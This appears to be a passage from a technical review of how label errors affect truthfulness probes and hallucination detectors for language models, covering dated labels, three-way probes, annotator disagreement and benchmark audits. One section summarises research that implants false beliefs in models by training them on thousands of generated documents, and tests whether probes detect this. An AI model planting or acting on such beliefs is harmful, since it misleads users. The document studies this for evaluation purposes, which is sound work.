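The simplest precaution is to put the date in the statement. "In 2021, Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania" will still be true in 2040, so its label doesn't go out of date. The position should not have changed hands during the chosen year, since "In 2023" would fit both Wolf and his successor.

Hossain and colleagues' results support using a specific date. Asking the models for "the current, most up-to-date fact" made the new answer win in only 15% to 42% of conflicts, far fewer than the date prefix did. But models often handle dates poorly. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, paired 2,003 past facts with right and wrong dates. The best five of 18 models gave the correct answer a higher probability with the right date than with a wrong one in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Even the most consistent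 model was right in every comparison for only 6% of the facts. A dated label can therefore be correct when the model has no clear representation of the date for a probe to recover.

A dataset should also record when each label was valid. If Wolf's entry includes the start and end dates of his term, a short program can produce the right label for any question date or model cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues used such histories to label drift, and their results with uncertain cutoffs suggest that a rough cutoff is enough for this.

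Finally, researchers should re-check labels before refitting a probe, particularly for a newer model, because a statement in the first row of the governor table may then belong in the second. They can start with positions whose holders change often. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues that checked 20% of queries, choosing them by the rate of past changes caught 49% of the outdated facts and choosing them by the drift probe caught 63%, while random checks would catch 20%. However, the simulation corrected the models' answers, not a probe's training labels.

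None of these six studies measures whether adding dates to statements or re-checking labels improves a truthfulness probe. A direct test would fit the same type of probe three times to one set of statements, using labels from 2021, labels as of the model's cutoff and current labels, then repeat this with a year in every statement. Scoring each probe separately on changed and unchanged facts would show how much the old labels harm the probe and how much of that harm the dates prevent.

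## Contested claims and claims that are neither true nor false

A date can fix an outdated label, but some sentences have no correct label. "Please pass the salt" is a request, and "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is about a place in a cartoon. Other claims depend on a definition, such as the claim that a tomato is a vegetable. Informed people disagree about others because the evidence is incomplete or the claim includes a value judgement.

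Some claims are contested or neither true nor false, and a dataset with only two labels must either leave them out or label them true or false anyway. Labeling them makes the probe depend partly on where they happen to lie in activation space. A probe score near 0.5 isn't a reliable way to identify them either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that such a score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the probe needs more training, or that the sentence has no truth value.

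### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe, sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning), that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They define these labels relative to $K$, what the language model retained from training. A statement $\phi$ is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a threshold above 0.5, and false if $P(\text{not } \phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$. If both probabilities are below $\zeta$, the statement is neither, so this category includes facts that the model never learned.

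Nobody can list everything a model has retained, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names. A program learned which letter sequences are common in real names and generated new names from them, giving statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They combined these with true and false statements about cities, the medical uses of drugs, and word definitions.

sAwMIL trains three linear probes, one for each answer. The "true" probe works like this:

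1. Treat each statement as a bag of token activations. The bag has a label but its tokens don't, and a positive label means only that at least one token carries the signal.
2. Fit a version of the support vector machine that expects few useful tokens per positive bag, and use it to score every token in those bags.
3. Keep the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, but only if they come from the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part starts at "Latvia".
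4. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens, with all the others as negative examples.

The directions for "true" and "false" don't have to be opposites. A last step rescales the three scores to $z_k$ and converts them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The probe can also abstain, using a method called conformal prediction. For each possible label $y$, it calculates

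$$s_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \big(p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\big)\Big),$$

which is low when $y$ is well ahead of the other labels. On a separate calibration set, the researchers find the value $q$ that $s_y$ stays below for 90% of the recorded labels. For a new statement, the probe answers only if exactly one label has $s_y \le q$.

If $q = 0.4$ and the probabilities of true, false and neither are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the values of $s_y$ are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. Only the value for "true" is below $q$, so the probe outputs "true". If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the lowest value is 0.475, which is above $q$, so the probe abstains.

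Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method rules out the recorded label for at most about 10% of new statements, as long as these resemble the calibration set. This is a weaker guarantee than their description of the answers as correct 90% of the time, because the probe doesn't always answer. If it answers only half the time, up to a fifth of its answers could be wrong. The guarantee also applies to the recorded label, so errors in the calibration labels carry over.

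### Five criteria

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. They lowered this score in proportion to how often the probe abstained.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Accuracy on new statements from the same dataset | MCC above 0.7, except for one model on medicine |
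| Generalisation | Accuracy on the other datasets | Average MCC between 0.62 and 0.90 |
| Selectivity | No "true" or "false" answers for "neither" statements | The probe recognised most of them |
| Manipulation | Opposite shifts along the direction have opposite effects on the probability of the right ending | 80% of statements for the "true" direction and 76% for "false", leaving out failed cases |
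| Locality | A larger effect on the right ending than on random tokens | Most models passed |

In one Qwen model, a difference-in-means probe with its own conformal intervals recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements about words. This shows that a two-way probe can confidently label meaningless claims true or false. It doesn't show that sAwMIL does better because it learns from bags of tokens, since sAwMIL had also trained on invented names and the difference-in-means probe had not.

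The manipulation test is lenient, because it counts a success even if moving towards "true" consistently makes the right ending less likely. Both Gemma-2-9B models and the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B still failed it. Locality is also easy to satisfy, because the probability of a random string of tokens is already near zero and can hardly fall further.

The signals for true and false were usually strongest between half and three-quarters of the way through the network, and in the last two tokens of the statement. In models without chat training, the two signals sometimes peaked at different layers. Probes trained on word definitions generalised best, with an average MCC of 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicine. Those trained on cities generalised worst, perhaps because they also learned features specific to places.

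The "neither" signal seems to mostly reflect unfamiliarity. It peaked near the end of the statement, but it sometimes appeared as early as the name "Staakess", before the statement reached its claim. In Llama 3 8B, statements about moniliasis, a real medical condition, also fell close to the "neither" region. This makes the probe useful for detecting when a model lacks knowledge. But a disputed claim about abortion or gun ownership contains only familiar words, so we have no reason to expect the probe to classify it as "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their datasets contain no opinions.

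### Changing what counts as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*) tested how much a truth probe depends on which class the "neither" statements are assigned to. They used the same 16 models and three subjects, and added statements from fiction. They first trained sAwMIL's "true" probe with everything else labelled "not true". Then they moved one group of "neither" statements into the "true" class, retrained the probe and counted how many ordinary true statements it classified differently. As a control, they did the same using random vectors with the same mean and spread as real activations. They also repeated the experiment with a difference-in-means probe.

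| Relabelled as true | sAwMIL: cities | sAwMIL: medicine | sAwMIL: words | Difference in means: cities | Difference in means: medicine | Difference in means: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 23.9% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

These are the published percentages. Some don't match the counts beside them. For fiction and words, for example, the counts give 9.0%.

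The experiment relabels every statement of one kind, which changes the definition of "true" to "true or about something invented", so it doesn't measure the effect of random label errors. If a probe's classifications change, it may simply have learned the new definition.

Dies and colleagues interpret the changes as a weakness in how the models represent truth. They argue that training or optimisation can't be the cause, because the activations stayed the same. They think models represent familiar fiction stably, but not unfamiliar claims that look factual. Their distance measurements partly support this. The average distance from true statements was 0.33 to 0.58 for invented names, depending on the subject, and 1.30 to 2.28 for fiction.

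But fixed activations show only that the language model didn't change. The probes did change, and the two kinds gave opposite results. We can see why in a simple example with the true statements at $(1, 0)$, the false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and an equal number of "neither" statements at $(0, k)$. The table shows how far each probe's direction turns when we relabel the "neither" statements from "not true" to "true".

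| Position of the "neither" group | Difference in means | Widest-margin probe |
|---|---|---|
| Near, $k = 1$ | 37° | 90° |
| Far, $k = 3$ | 90° | 37° |

The difference in means averages all the statements, so a distant group shifts it more than a nearby one. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between the classes, which depends on their closest points, so a nearby group affects it more. This matches the experiment, where invented names had the larger effect on sAwMIL and fiction had the larger effect on the difference in means. Dies and colleagues dismiss the fiction result as an artefact of relying on class averages, but the result for invented names may equally be an artefact of relying on nearby points. In the example, the probes turn by up to 90 degrees even though true and false statements are perfectly separate, so a large turn doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly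 organised.

The 40.6% for word definitions has other possible causes. There were 3,500 statements with invented words and only 2,469 true ones, so the invented ones made up most of the new "true" class. The original probe was also weak on this subject. It classified about 70% of the true definitions as true, compared with 94% of the true statements about cities. But the amount of relabelling can't explain everything. In medicine, Dies and colleagues relabelled similar numbers of invented and fictional statements (1,000 and 804), and sAwMIL's classifications changed about nine times as often for the invented ones.

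The way researchers label meaningless sentences can change how a probe classifies ordinary factual statements. Anyone who publishes a truth probe should therefore report how they labelled such sentences.

### What people used to believe

Some false claims were once the informed view. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied such claims with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, an AI model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". It also wrote 120 that the character would have rejected, also false and on similar topics.

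A truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave average scores of −1.10 to the old beliefs, −0.97 to the claims already rejected at the time, and 0.41 to statements that were true both then and now. The probe therefore did not score the old beliefs as true, although they were once accepted. A second probe, trained to separate the old beliefs from the already rejected claims, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

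The average scores are better evidence than the cosine, since Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero even between truth probes that transferred almost perfectly. The 95.2% may also reflect differences in wording, because the two sets of statements came from different prompts. Still, the model clearly has some information that distinguishes old beliefs from other falsehoods. If annotators followed an outdated consensus, a probe could learn to use this information, much as it can with familiarity.

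Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether playing a character changes what the probe detects. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the old beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". A more intensive method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview, raised the scores by about 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The more intensive training therefore changed the model's behaviour much more than it changed the probe's scores.

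### Facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe specific falsehoods, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. Their most successful method was to generate 40,000 documents supporting the false claim, including news articles and textbooks, and train the model on a mix of these and ordinary web text. They compared this method with the most effective of 20 system prompts and with direct edits to the model's weights.

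They then applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge to pairs of statements, one with the implanted claim and one with the real fact. Whether the claim came from the documents or the prompt, the probe usually classified it as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, so the probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it firmly.

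This seems to conflict with the role-play results, where adopting a character hardly moved the old beliefs towards "true". The difference may come from the prompts. Slocum and colleagues chose theirs by how well they convinced the model of one claim, while a character prompt describes a person without arguing for any particular belief.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects without implanting them, and trained probes leaving out one of the 60 subjects each time. The probes caught most of the falsehoods. The most plausible false claims were about recent events. When claims were implanted by training the model on documents, the probes missed all the false ones about events after its original training data ended and three of the five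 about earlier recent events.

Even successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The generated training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected traces of those documents.

These experiments fit the earlier explanation of truth directions, in which "true" means whatever the model's training text consistently supports. If most of that text took one side of a dispute, a probe might classify that side as true even if the probe's training set contained no disputed claims. But Slocum and colleagues implanted one coherent story at a time and did not test a model trained on strong arguments for both sides.

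### Political, moral and scientific disputes

There is little direct evidence on contested claims. The most relevant experiment is in *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which trains truth and morality probes only on uncontroversial statements, using prompts that don't assign the model a character. It then has the model play a conservative or a liberal and applies the probes to 360 political claims on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity, and to 300 actions on 30 topics, such as abortion and labour unions.

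The hypothesis is that the same probe will classify "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" as true for the conservative and untrue for the liberal. GPT-5-mini supplied the answer expected from each side, which the paper treats as a guess about what partisans endorse. The design can therefore test whether the probe's classification depends on the viewpoint in the prompt, but not whether the classification is correct.

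It also mixes two kinds of controversy. Courts and election officials found no massive fraud in the 2020 election, so the claim that there was massive fraud should be labeled false even though many voters believe it. Whether an abortion is wrong can't be settled in the same way. A dataset should not mark a claim as contested merely because many people dispute it.

Other evidence is indirect. In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, most probes tracked a statement's political leaning more closely than its correctness, so a probe's output on a political claim could reflect the claim's leaning. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well from facts to ethical judgements, but they scored each judgement against a single answer. None of these studies tests a probe on questions that scientists currently disagree about.

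### Majority votes, shares, several labels or none

Before choosing a label for a disputed claim, we need to know why the annotators disagree. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate mistakes from differences of interpretation. If everyone is trying to find the same answer, annotator $i$'s label for item $j$ reflects a shared truth $\mu_j$ plus errors, which come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's habits and momentary lapses. If the annotators interpret the item differently, each has their own truth,

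$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in interpretation.

They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and the reasons given, without knowing who had given them. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher for ambiguous items. This comparison is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. But the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Many of the apparent errors were therefore interpretations that the annotators still held two months later.

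Chew and colleagues suggest checking what best predicts whether one annotator accepts another's label. If the best predictor is the item, the annotators probably share one standard and we can combine their labels. If it is who wrote the label, or which two annotators are involved, keeping the labels separate makes more sense.

We can work out what combining labels does to a difference-in-means probe. Let $s_i$ be the share of annotators who call statement $i$ true. If we count each statement partly as true and partly as false, in these proportions, and the shares average one half over $n$ statements, then

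$$\theta_{\text{DM}} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2s_i - 1)\,h_i.$$

The table compares the resulting weight, $2s_i - 1$, with the weights under a majority vote and under a rule that keeps only unanimous items.

| Annotators who answer "true" | Majority vote | Label shares | Unanimous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | tie | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 |

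A majority vote works well when annotators make independent mistakes about a claim that has a correct answer. When they hold different views, the vote only measures which view is more common among them. A larger panel then makes the label more repeatable but not more accurate. If 60% of the available annotators hold a view, a panel of three will return it 65% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

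Training a probe on the share of annotators who chose each label preserves their disagreement. If seven of ten annotators call a statement true, a logistic probe trained on that share has the lowest loss for the statement when it predicts 0.7, whereas the majority label would push the prediction towards 1. But the prediction then estimates how many annotators would call the claim true, not the probability that it is true. A share of 0.5 could also come from either a claim that divides experts or one that is too vague to judge.

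Leaving out disputed items avoids forcing a label on them, and seems the safest choice for training a probe on plain facts. However, the probe will still score any disputed claim it is later given. Which items are left out also depends on who does the labelling, since annotators who share a political outlook may all agree on a claim that others dispute.

Giving each claim several labels preserves the most information. One field could record whether the claim has a truth value, another whether experts disagree, and a third which definition applies. If the dispute is only about a definition, the statement can include it. "Tomatoes are vegetables in the culinary sense" and "Tomatoes are vegetables in the botanical sense" can then have different labels. For value judgements, the dataset can keep each annotator's answer, so researchers can train separate probes for groups that interpret the claims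 differently. This takes more work, and small groups may provide too few labels to train a reliable probe.

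## Scoring a probe against imperfect test labels

Random errors in the test labels make a good probe look worse than it is, while errors that the probe shares with the labels make it look better.

### Random errors lower the score

As before, let $a$ be the share of items labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share of those labelled false that are really true. Let $A$ be the AUROC that the probe would get with correct labels. The measured AUROC compares a random item labelled true with a random item labelled false, which gives four cases:

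| Item labelled true | Item labelled false | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really true | really false | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| really false | really false | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| really true | really true | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| really false | really true | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting one half gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-a-b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

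With 10% errors in each class, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.86$, and a perfect probe scores 0.90. The 0.8 is $1-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the error rates in the two classes, and random training errors shorten the difference in means by the same factor. Random errors don't change which of two probes is better, but they shrink the gap between their scores, so detecting the gap takes more test data.

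Label errors lower the measured AUROC more when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and we flip 5% of all labels at random. The group labelled "hallucination" then contains 95 real ones and 45 correct answers, so 32% of its labels are wrong, compared with only 0.6% in the other group. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.80 on these labels.

### Shared errors raise it

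The formula assumes that the mislabelled items are a representative sample of their true class. In the earlier example, annotators sometimes follow familiarity instead of truth. If they do so on 40% of the items where the two disagree, 20% of all labels are wrong. The table gives the AUROC of three probes against the correct labels and against these faulty ones, with the same noise as before.

| Probe | Correct labels | Faulty labels |
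|---|---|---|
| Detects only truth | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Difference in means, fitted to the faulty labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Detects only familiarity | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The formula still works for the first probe, because familiarity doesn't affect its score. The second probe is worse than the first at detecting truth but measures 0.07 higher. The third measures 0.70 although it can't detect truth at all. Splitting the data at random into training and test sets doesn't help, because the same annotators labelled both.

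### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote all 817 questions and reference answers in *TruthfulQA* themselves. They kept 437 questions that GPT-3 did not consistently answer correctly, then wrote 380 similar ones without testing them. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" qualifies. This standard makes sense for grading a model, but it gives a probe some "true" examples that make no claim.

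Two outside researchers checked the labels. One saw a true and a false reference answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the label on 7% of the questions. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers as false. They suspect that some of the disagreements were mistakes the outside researchers made under time pressure.

Seven disagreements in 100 questions are compatible with a true disagreement rate of roughly 3% to 14%. If all the disagreements were random label errors, a perfect probe would score between 0.86 and 0.97. If a probe scored 0.99, then probably either most of the disputed labels are right or the probe reproduces the label errors.

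Some answers can also go out of date. In a sample of 256 questions, 19 gave no time range although the answer depended on one, and about 15 of those answers could plausibly change, such as the date of the most recent pandemic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also reports incorrect reference answers, as well as the presence of TruthfulQA in models' training data. A model trained on the reference answers might represent them as true even where they are wrong.

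Another problem with the original multiple-choice version is that its wrong options often paraphrase each other, so the odd one out is usually right. The decision tree mentioned earlier relies on such clues. Its 79.6% accuracy is theoretical, and an actual implementation answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

In 2025 the benchmark's developers released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. They replied that earlier results were probably still valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set, whereas the original should have been easier if the extra options had helped models guess. This is weak evidence because random guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 22% with the original ones. Scores on the two versions were also closely correlated, but differences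 in the models' general ability could explain that.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested the repaired version by fine-tuning a small language model only on the answer options, not the question text, for half the questions. The model then picked the correct answer for 83% of the other half. On MMLU, the same method reached 39%, where chance is 25%.

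Style may not account for all of the 83%. Many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences, such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack", which a language model may know is false without seeing the question. A probe trained and tested on TruthfulQA could still use any remaining stylistic clues, so its accuracy should be compared with that of a text classifier that never sees the question.

### MMLU and an audit by 114 models

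Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions had errors. This sample overrepresents small subjects, so they adjusted for subject size and estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the whole dataset have errors.

The error rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had errors, and about a third of the questions had a wrong stored answer. For example, the stored answer to a question about how best to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send American and European army teams to West Africa. In five of the subjects with the most errors, annotators agreed fairly well on which questions were faulty, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.64 and 1.

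Besides reversed labels, the 6.49% includes unclear questions, badly separated options, and questions with no correct option or several. We need to decide how each kind of fault affects the probe's test statements before we can use this figure as the error rate in the AUROC formula.

In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the benchmark's answers on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the benchmark. A probe that reads such a model's activations could share the test labels' errors even if it was trained on clean data.

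Checking questions by hand is slow. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a method for analysing exams that relates the chance of a right answer to a person's ability. They used the version

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(k(m - m_0)\big),$$

where $m$ is a model's overall ability, $m_0$ the item's difficulty and $k$ the steepness of the curve. The chance of matching the stored answer goes from $c$ for weak models to $d$ for strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If the second curve fits better, strong models are less likely to choose the stored answer than weak ones, and they flag the item.

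The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. If the 3% applies to all the unflagged items, the method found about 700 mislabelled or subjective items and missed about 550 such items.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which gave the final verdicts after reading several strong models' judgements. If strong models make the same mistake, the method could flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 could confirm the error. The audit's seven benchmarks cover preferences, mathematics and science but do not include MMLU or TruthfulQA, so the error rates don't apply to those two.

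Land and Bikel also found that one reward model (a model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them) matched 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for comparable models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Either way, learning the label errors would have raised its benchmark score.

### How automatic judges err

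Hallucination studies usually label a model's own answers automatically, and each labelling method makes different mistakes. The table uses Valjakka and colleagues' counts for 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, of which a human annotator judged 166 correct and 134 hallucinated. The last column uses the AUROC formula to calculate what a perfect detector would score, assuming the label errors are random within each class.

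| Source of the labels | Correct answers labelled hallucinated | Hallucinations labelled correct | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 25 | 68 | 0.70 |
| Entailment model | 155 | 1 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, must find support in the stored answer | 110 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same instruction | 27 | 16 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4, checks for factual errors | 20 | 13 | 0.89 |
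| Claude Opus 4.7, checks for factual errors | 17 | 18 | 0.88 |

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. A full sentence rarely follows from a short stored answer, so the entailment model used here labelled almost everything a hallucination. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake under the strict instruction, which penalises answers for including true details that the stored answer lacks. In a further test of strict judging, removing such details reduced the share of correct answers labelled as hallucinations from 52.9% to 23.2%.

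ROUGE-L's errors here are mostly hallucinations labeled as correct answers, but only because Valjakka and colleagues tuned its threshold to between 0.03 and 0.07. Published studies have used much higher thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, which would probably label many correct answers, especially long ones, as hallucinations.

The human labels aren't perfect either. They come from one annotator, so some of the errors in the table may be the annotator's. Since errors in the automatic labels depend on length and detail, a detector that responds to either could score higher than the last column suggests.

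AI judges can be very accurate when a question has one specific answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how closely AI judges agreed with a rule-based checker on difficult mathematics problems, using Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to kappa. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged correctness on its own and 0.98 when it compared the answer with a stored one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it used the stored answer. Open-ended answers are therefore hard to grade partly because a short stored answer doesn't settle whether everything in a longer answer is true.

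### Detectors tested with noisy labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tests five detectors with noisy labels on TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which a hallucination is an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. SelfCheckGPT compares several sampled answers, three others prompt an AI judge, and the last is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned to classify text. The noise experiments don't include an activation probe.

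The table gives accuracy against clean test labels, an AI judge's labels, and clean labels with 15% flipped at random. Random flips should change accuracy from $\alpha$ to $0.15 + 0.7\alpha$, which gives the last column.

| Detector | Clean | AI judge's labels | Random flips | Predicted for flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.7% | 74.7% | 57.8% | 68.0% |
| AI judge | 74.9% | – | 66.4% | 67.4% |
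| AI judge, three examples | 73.8% | 93.0% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| AI judge, optimised prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.7% | 68.5% | 60.5% | 65.9% |

The prediction is accurate to about one point for the three prompted judges. The other two detectors' scores fall further than predicted, probably because their thresholds were chosen to maximise F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the test set, so the noisy labels could also have moved the thresholds.

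Scoring against the AI judge's labels instead of the clean labels raised measured accuracy by about 20 points for the two detectors that seem to be variants of that judge, because they share many of its mistakes. Measured accuracy fell slightly for the other two, but F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.763 for SelfCheckGPT and from 0.663 to 0.708 for Mistral. The judge labels about 37% more answers as hallucinations than the clean labels do, and F1 tends to rise when the positive class is larger. So a higher F1 doesn't always mean that a detector and its labels share errors.

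Noisy training labels had less effect. Fine-tuning Mistral on any of the four noisy sets lowered its F1 on clean test labels from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The performance of the judge that used three labelled examples hardly changed. The paper's introduction says that patterned errors did significant harm, unlike random ones, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two, which the numbers support.

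The paper also tests ReDeEP, which does read a model's internal computations, including attention patterns. ReDeEP had an AUROC of about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, but the paper tested it only with clean labels, and it couldn't process between 14% and 22% of the answers because their contexts were too long. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how noisy training labels affect an activation probe. The formulas for noisy test labels apply to any detector, since they depend only on its scores.

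### Two better examples

Two papers from October 2026 check the labels behind their activation probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 conversations in 28 families, labelled by whether the assistant says something it believes to be false. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%.

To get this estimate, they had Claude Fable 5 judge a new random sample from each family. They kept sampling until they could conclude, with 95% confidence across all the families together, that at most 5% of the labels in each were wrong. One family failed, with 5 errors in 299 conversations when the test allowed 4. They removed those five and reported the failure. Finally, they weighted the families by size to get the overall rate.

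Errors this rare would lower a measured AUROC of 0.95 by less than 0.01. However, the estimate measures disagreement with Claude Fable 5, so it misses any mistakes that Claude shares with the labels. Earlier filtering removed more than half of the original 455,899 conversations. The remaining labels may be cleaner partly because the filtering removed hard cases, and a probe might do worse on those cases.

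*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* keeps the stored labels in its main results, but an appendix reports what changes after correcting the grader's mistakes mentioned earlier, such as marking "true" as wrong when the stored answer was "yes". The AUROC of the probe for correct answers rose by at most 0.004. The largest change in any reported result was a drop from 79.7% to 77.9% in the share of one type of failure that the probe missed.

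Another result was more sensitive to label errors. A classifier that reads a sparse version of the activations had to distinguish two types of failure and beat the best baseline without activations by 0.05 AUROC, a margin set in advance. With the stored labels, it led by 0.049 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.055 in the 8-billion one. Without the questions whose labels were suspect, it led by 0.065 and 0.083. The text baselines may have predicted from a question's wording whether the grader was likely to make a mistake, in which case the faulty labels raised the baselines' scores and made the activations look less useful. The paper notes that the removed questions may also have differed in other ways.

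### How many labels to check

To correct a measured AUROC, we need separate estimates of $a$ and $b$, so we should draw a random sample from each labelled class. The people who check the labels shouldn't see the stored ones. If the error rate is $e$ and we check $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is about

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{3.84\,e(1-e)}{w^2}.$$

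If we only want to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit $r$, we need to check $n \ge \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-r)$ examples and find no errors.

| Aim | Items to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | about 140 |
| Estimate a rate near 7% to within 2 points | about 625 |
| Show that the rate is below 5%, if no errors turn up | 59 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no errors turn up | 299 |

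Hollinsworth and colleagues needed larger samples because they tested many groups at once. They divided the 5% by 29, which raises the 59 in the table to 125 per group.

Suppose a probe's measured AUROC is 0.86, and we check 200 items in each class and find 20 label errors in each. Solving the AUROC formula for $A$ gives 0.95, but the uncertainty in $a$ and $b$ alone leaves a range of about 0.92 to 0.99. The correction also assumes that the errors are random. Scoring the probe directly on the 400 checked items, with their labels corrected, is often better. It doesn't require that assumption, and its margin is about 0.02 either way if the probe's AUROC is 0.95. If only 1% of the labels in each class were wrong, the correction would be more precise, with a margin of about 0.01 either way, but only if the errors were random.

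Checking only the items on which the probe and the label disagree is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it biases the probe's score upwards because items on which both are wrong still count as correct. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the probe is right 90% of the time. Both are wrong on 1% of items, so the probe scores 91% after we fix every disagreement. If the probe instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels, there are no disagreements to check, and it scores 100%.
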